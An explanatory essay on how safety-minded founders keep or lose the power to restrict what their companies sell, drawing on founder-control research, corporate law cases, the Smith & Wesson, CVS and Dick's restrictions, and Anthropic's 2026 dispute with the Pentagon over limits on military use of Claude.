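# What happens to safety-minded founders inside companies that must sell the technology

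## What founders can limit, and how they lose the power to limit it

Safety-minded founders start or lead a company whose product they believe could do serious harm, and try to limit what the company sells. The best-known work in artificial intelligence. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. The problem is older than AI, and makers of guns, messaging apps and ice cream have also faced it.

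A company needs investors, staff and customers, and any of them may want it to sell something the founder would rather hold back. Founders start out with nearly all the power to decide these disputes, but they usually trade it away gradually for the money that makes the company valuable.

### What counts as restraint

Restraint here means a limit that a firm's leaders put on what it builds, releases or sells, at some commercial cost, because of the harm they expect. A firm that gives a tenth of its profits to malaria research does not meet this definition, because it has not limited its product. Nor does a firm that pulls a drug because a regulator banned it, or one that loses no sales by promising never to build a weapon that no customer wants. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a limit loses a firm any sales, since often only the firm knows what it could have sold.

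Leaders can set a limit at four points. They can decline to build something. Jan Koum and Brian Acton, the founders of WhatsApp, kept advertising out of their messaging app because it would have required user data. They can also build something and not release it. By June 2026 Anthropic had not widely released its Mythos model and was using it with partners to find and close security holes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic files for IPO*. They can turn away certain buyers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had refused to supply face recognition to a California police force that wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras. Or they can sell to a buyer and forbid some uses. Anthropic refused in 2026 to remove such guardrails for the US government, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

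The later a limit applies in the process of building and selling the technology, the more people can undo it. Reversing a decision not to build takes months of work, but two lawyers can remove a ban on certain uses in an afternoon by agreeing on a new contract.

### Votes, board seats and executive office

Founders can hold control as shareholders, as directors and as chief executive. Shareholders elect the board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive, and it approves share sales, mergers and big changes of strategy. The chief executive makes most other decisions, including whether a product ships next week, but this is also the easiest of the three positions for a founder to lose.

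Founders lose voting power mostly through dilution. When a company raises money, it issues new shares to the investors, which reduces the percentage everyone else owns. If a founder owns 40% and her company sells 20% of itself in each of three rounds, she keeps four-fifths of her percentage each time and ends with 40% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20.5%.

Super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, greatly increase her voting power. Suppose her shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. She now holds 20.48 of every 100 shares, which gives her 204.8 votes against 79.52 for everyone else combined, or about 72% of the total.

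| | Founder's shares | Her votes at one per share | Her votes at ten per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | 40% | 40% | 87% |
| After round 1 | 32% | 32% | 82% |
| After round 2 | 25.6% | 25.6% | 77% |
| After round 3 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 72% |

She keeps a majority of the votes until her stake falls below one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1%, which takes seven rounds on these terms. The example assumes that nobody else holds ten-vote shares and that investors accept the arrangement, which many won't do unless they are very eager to invest.

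Founders and investors negotiate board seats. Investors commonly ask for one or more as a condition of investing, and a founder can lose control of the board while still owning a great deal of stock. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), a study of founder control by the business-school professor Noam Wasserman, describes what happened to Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. Within two years Cirne had raised two large rounds of venture capital and given the investors three of the five board seats. At the next round, the board decided that the company needed a chief executive with more business experience and replaced him. His successor sold Wily for $375 million in 2006. Cirne said he could never have built that much value himself, but he still regretted the early decisions. He funded his next company himself for as long as he could and made sure to keep control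 of its board.

Cirne's position was ordinary. In Wasserman's sample, founders owned more than half the equity in 41% of companies, but founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats in only 21%. Majority ownership did not correlate significantly with control of the board or with whether a founder was still chief executive.

### How often boards replace founders

*The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) examined 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In the fourth year 40% still held the job, and fewer than a quarter led their company's initial public offering. Four out of five founders were forced out. Wasserman gave figures that were a little milder in a later talk at Stanford, *When Founders are Replaced* (2012). Half of the founders had gone after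 slightly more than four years, the board had started the change in 73% of cases, and 52% of founders had lost the job by the third round of financing.

Most of the founders in these figures had no quarrel with their investors over safety. They were usually replaced because the company had outgrown their skills. The figures are still relevant because when a company replaces its chief executive, it loses any limit that existed only in that person's head.

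Wasserman found that a founder's risk of being replaced rises when the company finishes developing its product, and again each time it raises money. Founders who want to hold back a product therefore become more likely to lose their jobs once it works, and there is little to hold back before then.

Could a founder simply refuse the money? Some do, and it seems to cost them. Wasserman's 2008 article describes the choice as one between being "rich" and being "king": founders who give up more equity to attract partners, staff and investors build more valuable companies, and often lose the top job in the process. The 2017 study tested this on 6,130 American technology and life-sciences start-ups, surveyed between 2005 and 2012. Wasserman gave each company a score of 0, 1 or 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and one if insiders held most of the board. He then compared the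 score with the price that investors had put on the company at its latest financing. Each extra point went with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower, by his reckoning. (Read the usual way, his regression coefficients imply a drop of about 15% to 18%; the published percentages are how much *more* a company is worth when the founder has let go of one level of control.)

The lower figure comes from companies that answered the survey more than once, so it compares each company with itself over time. This removes fixed differences between firms, such as one having had a better idea to begin with. It doesn't establish the direction of causation. Investors may demand more control of companies they already think will be valuable, and Wasserman says his tests don't assume a direction. The companies were also small, with a median of 26 employees and $7 million raised. He expected the trade-off to be stronger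 in industries that need a lot of capital but found no significant difference. That is some reason to think the trade-off also applies to AI labs, although a lab that raises billions is far outside the range of the sample.

### What directors owe the other shareholders

Even a founder who keeps a majority of the votes can't run the company however she likes, because directors owe duties to the company and to all its shareholders, including those she can outvote. Two American cases show how far those duties reach.

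Henry Ford owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company in 1916, and nobody sat on its board without his approval. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10%, sued when Ford stopped paying special dividends. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the company had a surplus of almost $112 million, and Ford planned to put nearly all the profits into a huge new plant. He was also cutting the price of a car from $440 to $360, although he could have sold every car at the old price and brought in at least $48 million more a year. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. The judges answered that a business company is set up and run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders."

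Lawyers have quoted that line for a century, but it goes further than the decision itself. The judges made Ford pay a large dividend but, as Kawaguchi recounts, they overturned a lower court's order against the new plant. They also repeated the usual rule that courts leave dividends and investment to the directors unless there is fraud, bad faith or a serious abuse of discretion. Rhee (2023) calls the famous remark gratuitous. Roe (2021) asks why Ford talked about doing good in *Dodge v. Ford* when he had a business defense available. High wages kept unions out and the assembly line moving, and the plant would protect a near-monopoly. Roe argues that Ford could not say so in public without damaging himself with his workers and customers. If Roe is right, there was little generosity in the leading case on generosity in business. Roe adds that a company with Ford's market power has room to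 spend on other people's interests, but that competition leaves most companies much less.

The second case is closer to today's founders. Craigslist, the classified-ads site, charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark, its founder, and James Buckmaster, its chief executive, preferred this. A third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, disagreed, and after a long argument over making more money from the site, he sold his stake to eBay in 2004. EBay paid $32 million, of which Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each. The two men then held 71.6% of the company and eBay held 28.4%. When eBay launched a competing site in 2007, they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that kept eBay from buying more shares and made its existing stake hard to sell in one piece. They also offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, which diluted its stake to 24.9%,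 and changed the board elections so that eBay could no longer be sure of a seat.

In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor Chandler of Delaware's business court struck down the pill and the share offer but upheld the election change. The two men had argued that the pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chandler admired the service but rejected this defense. They had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, and he held that the "Inc." in the name had to mean that directors promote the company's value for its stockholders. He did not order them to sell advertising, and he noted that they could run the site as they liked while they held the majority. But he did not let them use the pill to impose their preferences on whoever came next.

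Ford and craigslist gave up profit to do people a favor rather than to prevent harm, but the law on directors' duties would treat a safety limit in much the same way. A director who argues that the limit protects the brand, prevents lawsuits or helps keep good engineers will almost always win, because courts do not second-guess a rational judgment that helping others will eventually benefit the company financially. A director who openly says the limit is right even if shareholders never profit from it is at risk, so a founder who believes this is legally safer hiding the real reason and giving another.

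Many boards put profit ahead of social commitments more than the law requires. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies shed these commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, summarizes the two causes they identify: directors fear a takeover by someone who would run the company for profit alone, and they wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize shareholder value.

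### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, created another option in 2013, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's for-profit company has become one.

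The public benefit corporation (PBC) form deals with craigslist's problem fairly well. A PBC's directors can say in public that they are giving up profit for the sake of the mission, and no shareholder can call that improper in itself. But the law does little to make them give up profit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a balancing decision passes if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in the outcome, and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that carefully considers a dangerous product and then sells it will nearly always meet that test.

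The purpose in the charter can be very broad. Anthropic's filings, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes, commit it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity." A board could cite those words to justify holding a model back or releasing it before a less careful competitor releases its own.

Only shareholders can sue. The people the product might hurt cannot, because the directors owe them no duty under the statute. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. Tom's Hardware put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion in June 2026, and 2% of that is almost $20 billion of stock. At a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. Both rules leave enforcement to shareholders, who mostly want their shares to go up. A shareholder who thinks the board cares too much about the mission can sue under the same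 right.

Winning a lawsuit over how directors balanced profit against the public benefit might not bring much. Unless a director had a conflict of interest, bad balancing does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so a company can use Delaware's standard waiver to spare its directors from damages. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its own rules require publication. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds very little public litigation over corporate purpose and reports that several scholars doubt the PBC form adds much, because courts already defer so much to ordinary directors. That doubt seems right about enforcement, but it understates the value of being free to state the real reason for a limit, which a founder with skeptical investors might value quite a lot.

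The same chapter also raises a concern that no choice of legal form removes. AI companies pay scarce engineers and suppliers of computing power partly in equity. Both want the equity to rise in value, and unlike ordinary shareholders they can cripple the company by leaving. A founder can hold the votes, the board and the top job and still be unable to carry out a decision that these engineers and suppliers oppose.

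### Three outcomes, and the cases nobody hears about

A founder's attempt at restraint has three results, which often differ: what happens to the founder's influence, to the firm, and to the restriction itself. Newmark and Buckmaster lost in court, yet they kept control of a thriving site that still sold no advertising space. Cirne lost his position, but his company did very well. A founder may keep her job by dropping the limit she cared about. She may also lose her job and see her successor keep the limit because customers have come to like it. A founder's removal is therefore weak evidence of whether the dangerous product went on sale.

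The known cases are also a biased sample, because failed attempts at restraint are easier to find than successful ones. A founder who resigns in protest makes the news, and a lawsuit produces sworn testimony; the eBay trial alone lasted nine days and took in more than a thousand exhibits. A lab that informally decides not to train a certain model leaves no public record, and neither does a founder who talks a customer out of a bad idea and stays in her job for another ten years. Venture capital has the opposite bias, since investors publicize their successes. In *The Founder's Dilemmas* (2012), Wasserman describes an older study in which a Harvard colleague asked venture capitalists about the failed companies they never put in a press release.

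The famous cases probably make restraint look more hopeless than it is. They also bias the picture the other way, because they leave out the many limits that lapse quietly when nobody inside the company thinks them worth a fight. Nobody knows how many limits quietly hold or quietly lapse, so a success rate based on the famous cases would mean very little. Those cases are better evidence of how a limit breaks, since a public fight forces people to say who wanted it gone and what power they used.

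## When buyers desert a firm that restricts its products

Customers without votes or board seats can still end a company's restriction by shopping elsewhere. If enough of them do, the owners will usually drop it. This happened at Smith & Wesson, the American gunmaker, after its chief executive agreed in 2000 to limits on the design and sale of its guns. Two retailers, CVS and Dick's Sporting Goods, later stopped selling products they thought harmful, but their restrictions lasted.

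### Ed Shultz's agreement with the government

American cities began suing gunmakers in 1998 over the cost of shootings. Smith & Wesson was then the country's largest handgun maker, and 32 cities and other governments sued it. In December 1999 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) threatened to sue as well, on behalf of the nation's public housing authorities. Andrew Cuomo, HUD's secretary, thought any one of these cases could bankrupt the industry.

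Ed Shultz, the chief executive, had run an office-furniture company before he entered the gun business. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history that relies heavily on Cuomo's memoir, describes his secret meetings with government lawyers, mostly at airports. He had voluntarily supplied child safety locks since 1997, so he seems to have cared about the harm guns cause. But he was also trying to end the lawsuits, and it is hard to say how much he would have conceded without them.

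Smith & Wesson signed the agreement on March 17, 2000. Under the terms HUD (2000) announced, the company would put locks on all its guns, give them hidden serial numbers, and spend 2% of its revenue on "smart guns" that only an authorized person can fire. Every new design had to include that technology within three years.

The terms for dealers went further. Dealers could not complete a sale until the buyer had passed a background check, or sell at a gun show unless every seller there ran checks. A buyer of several guns could take one home but had to wait two weeks for the rest. Distributors could supply only dealers who accepted these rules. A five-member commission, with one member from Smith & Wesson, would watch for violations, and the company would cut off dealers who sold a disproportionate number of guns later used in crimes. HUD estimated that 1.2% of dealers sold 57% of such guns.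 In return, the cities and counties that signed promised to drop their suits.

### The boycott and the sale

Three days later the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" (NRA-ILA, *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out*, 2000). The NRA also alarmed the gun trade by telling gun owners that the dealer rules would cover every gun in a shop, whoever had made it. By Hausman's count in a trade magazine, about 22,000 retailers stocked Smith & Wesson, and they had other brands to sell.

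In April the company published a "clarification" saying that the dealer rules applied only to its own products and that most of the agreement described things it already did. Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000), a press release from a gun-control group, cited this document as evidence that the settlement was a sham. Smith & Wesson was losing gun owners' business over rules that some gun-control campaigners considered nearly meaningless.

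Net sales fell by 37%, from $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million the year after, according to audited accounts that the company's eventual buyer, Saf-T-Hammer (2001), filed with regulators. (A company spokesman said at the time that sales had roughly halved.) The accounts show that sales fell by 42% in the United States but by only 8% abroad, so the guns themselves had probably not got worse.

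The whole American handgun business was shrinking too. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that handgun production had dropped by more than half over about a decade, as falling crime left fewer people wanting a gun for protection. An even decline would be around 7% a year, too small to explain most of Smith & Wesson's loss. A rival, Sturm, Ruger, also overtook it as the largest handgun maker in the summer of 2000, so the boycott almost certainly caused most of the loss.

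Shultz was out by September. In October the company laid off about 125 people. In May 2001 its British owner, the conglomerate Tomkins, sold it for $15 million. Tomkins had paid $112.5 million for it in 1987, according to the Associated Press's *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*.

Those two prices give only a rough measure of what the boycott cost. The buyer took on the lawsuits, and an analyst told the Associated Press that the price reflected them. Tomkins had also made Smith & Wesson declare it a dividend of $73.8 million in 1997, which Smith & Wesson then owed it as a loan. At the sale, Tomkins collected $20 million of this loan, with $30 million still to come, and wrote off the rest. It also had to return cash it had been holding for Smith & Wesson. Tomkins's announcement, *Tomkins Disposes of Smith & Wesson* (The Auto Channel, 2001), puts the net effect at a cash outflow of about £23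 million for Tomkins.

Tomkins might well have sold Smith & Wesson without a boycott, though surely for a higher price. It was getting out of food and garden products to concentrate on engineering, and the gunmaker was the last business in a division it was closing.

### What became of the agreement

The buyer, Saf-T-Hammer, was a five-person Arizona start-up whose president was a former Smith & Wesson vice president. It made trigger locks, but the new owners had a reason to oppose the agreement because they needed the customers back. In Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), an annual report to investors, they maintained that the agreement was not legally binding and that HUD, by then under President George W. Bush, had informally confirmed it would not enforce the agreement.

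The cities also did little of what they had promised. HUD's *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (June 2000) claimed that 17 local governments had already dropped their suits. Two years later Smith & Wesson told investors that nine of the cities and counties that signed the agreement had been suing it, and that none of the nine had permanently dismissed it from the case as the agreement required. It was still defending suits by Los Angeles, San Francisco, Detroit and St. Louis, all of which had signed. The company had lost more than a third of its sales over an agreement whose legal protection it mostly never received. In 2005 Congress passed a law shielding gunmakers from most such suits, which gave its competitors that protection without their having to make any concessions.

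The company continued some work on a smart gun, with $1.3 million in federal grants in the 2002 financial year, but little else from the agreement seems to have lasted. Sales recovered slightly that year, to $76.5 million. Childress (2015) recounts in *What Happened When a Major Gun Company Crossed the NRA* that by 2012 the company was sponsoring an NRA program, and its chief executive, James Debney, had joined an NRA circle reserved for donors of $1 million or more. In 2023 Smith & Wesson opened a new headquarters in Tennessee. Company officials told Fortune (2023) that it had left Massachusetts, its home since the 1850s, because proposed laws there would have stopped it from making certain weapons.

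Shultz said in a 2021 interview that he had no regrets and had thought other manufacturers would surely follow him, according to the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (*Former Smith & Wesson CEO*, 2021).

### Two retailers that kept their restrictions

CVS, one of the largest American pharmacy chains, stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 stores in September 2014. Larry Merlo, its chief executive, argued that a health-care company should not sell cigarettes. Tobacco had brought in about $2 billion a year (Fortune, 2015), less than 2% of CVS's revenue of roughly $127 billion.

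CVS also lost sales of the snacks and drinks that smokers buy with their cigarettes. But its earnings were rising a year later, because its other main business, managing prescription-drug benefits, more than made up for the loss, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. Its shares ended 2014 well above where they had started. The benefits business alone could explain that rise, so it is weak evidence that investors liked the tobacco decision, but they clearly did not punish the company much for it. Merlo stayed in charge until 2021, and CVS still sold no tobacco ten years after the ban began.

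Dick's Sporting Goods had angrier customers. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Ed Stack, the chief executive and the founder's son, learned that Dick's had sold the gunman a shotgun, though not the gun he used in the attack. Two weeks after the shooting, Stack stopped selling assault-style rifles and high-capacity magazines, and refused to sell any gun to customers under 21. Fortune (2018) judged the business risk of the rifle ban low, noting that Dick's had already taken such rifles out of its 715 main stores and sold them only at 35 Field & Stream shops.

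Dick's Sporting Goods lost about $300 million in sales in 2018 as customers left for Cabela's, Bass Pro and local gun dealers, Fortune (2019) reported. Its chief executive, Ed Stack, put the loss at $250 million, according to International Business Times. Either figure is around 3% of the company's sales. A $300 million loss would be more than $8 million for each of the 35 stores that had sold the banned rifles, so most of it must have come from other guns and from boots, tents and fishing rods that angry hunters bought elsewhere.

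It was hard to tell how investors viewed the policy. Dick's shares had their worst day in four months in March 2018, but the disappointing results covered a quarter that had ended before the policy began, and Davies (2018), in *Dick's Sporting Goods Is Tumbling*, blamed weak sales of its other products. A year later, the policy was hurting sales. Same-store sales had fallen by 2.2% in the latest quarter, according to TheBlaze's *After ending sales of 'assault-style' rifles, Dick's Sporting Goods to remove all*. Stack told analysts that public reaction was a "meaningful driver" of the declines, as *Fear & Loading* reported in the NRA's magazine, American Rifleman.

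Stack responded by selling fewer guns. Dick's had tried removing them from ten stores in late 2018, and in 2019 it removed them from 125 more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the company also scrapped about $5 million worth of unsold rifles instead of returning them to the makers. Guns earn thin margins, and other goods could fill the shelves. Same-store sales rose by 1.7% in the first half of 2019, and by the end of that year the shares were well above their price on the day of Stack's first announcement. In 2020 the company said it would remove guns from about 440 more stores. Stack stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and stayed on as executive chairman.

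### Did people smoke less, or buy elsewhere?

A smoker who can't buy cigarettes at CVS can usually buy them at a gas station within minutes. If every smoker does this, the restriction costs CVS $2 billion a year and prevents no harm.

Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing*, tried to measure how many households stopped buying cigarettes after CVS stopped selling them. All of the researchers worked for CVS, which paid for the study. In a national panel of households that scan everything they buy, they found 8,952 that had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS ended sales. Of these, 185 had bought them only at CVS, 453 at CVS and elsewhere, and 8,314 only elsewhere. The researchers followed the households for a year and counted one as having stopped if it went six months without buying a pack.

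| Where the household bought cigarettes before the ban | Households | Stopped buying |
|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 19% |

The raw difference between households that bought cigarettes only at CVS and those that bought only elsewhere is misleading, because the CVS-only households were already light smokers. Their median purchase was four packs in three months, against ten for households that never bought at CVS, and occasional buyers are more likely to go six months without buying, whatever shops do. After adjusting for this and for income, age and other factors, Polinski and colleagues found the CVS-only households 38% more likely to stop buying cigarettes (95% confidence interval 6% to 81%). Households that had bought at both CVS and other shops showed no clear change.

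The researchers also looked at CVS-only households a year earlier, when CVS still sold cigarettes. That year 17% stopped buying them, compared with 27% after the ban, while the rate for everyone else stayed at 12%. This comparison is more convincing because it accounts for how often these households stop anyway. But it covers only 94 CVS-only households in the year of the ban, so the ten-point difference is nine or ten households.

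For a larger sample, the team compared store sales in 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with sales in three states where it had no stores. After the ban began, purchases in the 13 states gradually fell relative to the other three, with no immediate drop. The gap grew by 0.14 packs per smoker each month, adding up to 5.3 fewer packs per smoker over eight months. The researchers estimated the total reduction at 95 million packs, or 1% of sales in the 13 states.

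That result is open to doubt. If smokers were quitting because their usual shop had stopped selling cigarettes, purchases would probably have dropped at least a little in the first month. A gap that widens slowly could also come from some other difference between the two groups of states, and the comparison group has only three states. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 5.3 packs were 1% of what a smoker bought in eight months, the average smoker would be buying more than two packs a day, so either the pack count is too high or the true share is above 1%.

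The ban probably did stop some purchases, mostly by people who had bought cigarettes only at CVS, about 2% of the cigarette-buying households in the panel. The rest of CVS's cigarette sales seem to have moved to other stores. A 1% drop in cigarette sales across 13 states is a modest result for the $2 billion a year CVS gave up, but it is still a large number of cigarettes, and few companies could achieve even that alone.

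Gun buyers could also switch to other sellers. Those who left Dick's went to shops that still sold the rifles. Those who left Smith & Wesson went to makers that had not agreed to any restrictions, so the boycott may have shifted sales toward guns with fewer safeguards.

### Why Smith & Wesson gave way and the retailers did not

| | Smith & Wesson | CVS | Dick's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales at stake | Handguns, about three-quarters of revenue | Tobacco, under 2% | About 3% lost |
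| Organized opposition | NRA and gun dealers | Little | NRA |
| Could buyers switch? | Easily | Easily | Easily |
| Who controlled the firm | A British conglomerate | Scattered public shareholders | The founding family |
| Did rivals follow? | No | Not the other big chains | A few, in part |
| The restriction | Dropped within about two years | Lasted | Lasted and grew |

The share of revenue at stake best fits all three cases, but it has to include everything the objecting customers buy, not only the restricted product. By Smith & Wesson's own account, its new rules changed little about its guns, so complying with them might have been cheap. But it stood to lose the business of everyone who objected, and those people bought its main product. Dick's lost far more than its rifle sales for the same reason, but most of its customers came for sneakers and footballs and did not care about the restriction.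 An AI company that sells little besides access to its models is closer to Smith & Wesson than to CVS.

Organization clearly helped the boycott. Smokers had no equivalent of the NRA to tell them that CVS had betrayed them, and most probably didn't feel betrayed. But the NRA also opposed Dick's, which survived. Organized buyers seem to be fatal to a firm only when they also account for most of its revenue. A single customer can do the same damage without organizing anyone, as the Pentagon tried to do when it shut out Anthropic in 2026. Unlike the retailers, Smith & Wesson also depended on thousands of independent dealers to sell its products, and its agreement gave those dealers extra work and a reason to drop the brand.

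Government orders could not replace the lost sales. In a letter asking President Bush to keep the agreement, Schakowsky (2001), a member of Congress, reminded him that public housing authorities were going to favor Smith & Wesson when they bought guns for their police. But law enforcement bought only about 15% of the company's handguns in 2002, while ordinary consumers bought 65%.

Buyers could switch easily in every case, so ease of switching explains very little about which restrictions lasted. It may even have helped the restriction last at CVS, because smokers who could buy cigarettes at a gas station across the road had little reason to be angry with a pharmacy. Ease of switching matters much more for whether a restriction does any good.

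Ownership only partly explains whether a restriction lasts. Shultz was an employee of a subsidiary whose only shareholder was leaving the business. Stack and his relatives held most of the votes at Dick's through super-voting shares, so no investor could remove him over a bad year. Those two cases suggest that a restriction is safer under a founder's family than under a conglomerate. But the tobacco ban outlasted Merlo, who had no such protection and didn't need it because so little money was at stake. Family control probably mattered most in 2019, when Stack was losing sales over guns and chose to pull more of them.

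A patient owner might have saved the Smith & Wesson agreement for a while. The company lost $57.6 million in the year of the boycott, but $29 million of that was a write-down of goodwill, an accounting charge that used no cash. An owner who believed in the agreement could have absorbed the losses for another year or two and hoped that buyers would become less angry. The agreement would still have depended on the government keeping its side of the deal after an election.

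A firm that risks 2% or 3% of its sales can afford to restrict its products alone. CVS kept its tobacco ban without help from its rivals. A year after the ban began, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids was still using *One Year after Ending Tobacco Sales* to urge Walmart, Walgreens and Rite Aid to join. Walmart raised its minimum age for gun buyers to 21 on the day Stack announced his policy, but the customers Dick's lost could still buy assault-style rifles at other shops.

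Smith & Wesson's chief executive, Ed Shultz, brought Glock's lawyer into the talks in February 2000 because he knew his company could not safely act alone. Glock left the talks in early March. After Smith & Wesson announced its agreement with the government, Glock briefly considered signing because it feared losing police contracts, but then refused. Had it signed, gun owners would have had one fewer maker to switch to, and the NRA would have had two companies to punish. By May, HUD (2000) was responding to news reports that the other gunmakers had broken off talks and would wait for the November election, hoping that Bush would win.

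## When the government is the customer

Smith & Wesson's angry customers could stop buying its guns and urge others to do the same. A government can also forbid other companies to deal with a supplier and, under some laws, compel the supplier to provide the product. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with both because the company insisted on two restrictions on the military's use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's founders, who still controlled the company, refused to drop the restrictions.

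### From the $200 million contract to the refusal

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes a friendly relationship in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to help bring AI into the Pentagon's work.

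Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military, allowing it to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets with no person involved. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

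Anthropic had different reasons for the two restrictions. It said that current AI was too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and it offered to help with the research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought surveillance law was out of date because lawmakers had not planned for AI that can combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law therefore did not reassure him. The weapons restriction could presumably lapse once the models improved, but lifting the surveillance restriction would require better laws.

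In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, began trading emails and draft contract language. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the customer use the technology for anything legal, even if the seller's own restrictions would forbid it.

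A second quarrel grew out of the American operation on January 3 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about how the operation used Anthropic's technology. Michael later cited the reported concerns as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how its technology was used.

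Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and the military's business partners. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires, and take Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

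Amodei refused in public on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had offered several times to help the military move to another supplier.

### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation at 5:14 p.m. and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that no amount of punishment would change its position and that it would sue.

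The paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page justification on March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. A day or two later (the two courts give different dates) the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days.

The designation looks more like bargaining pressure or punishment than a response to a technical danger. On March 2, Michael called Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. On the morning of March 4, he sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe that he expected sabotage from a supplier he was still trying to sign. CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* noted that the Pentagon was also fighting a war in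 Iran with Claude running on its classified systems.

### Two laws and a split result

Hegseth relied on two laws, and challenges to designations under them go to different courts. Congress passed 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks. It lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national-security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines risk more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under it. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

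| | 2010 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Do open contract restrictions count as a risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Lin blocked the penalties in her case on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She reasoned that the 2010 law covers covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to ban military contractors from all dealings with the company.

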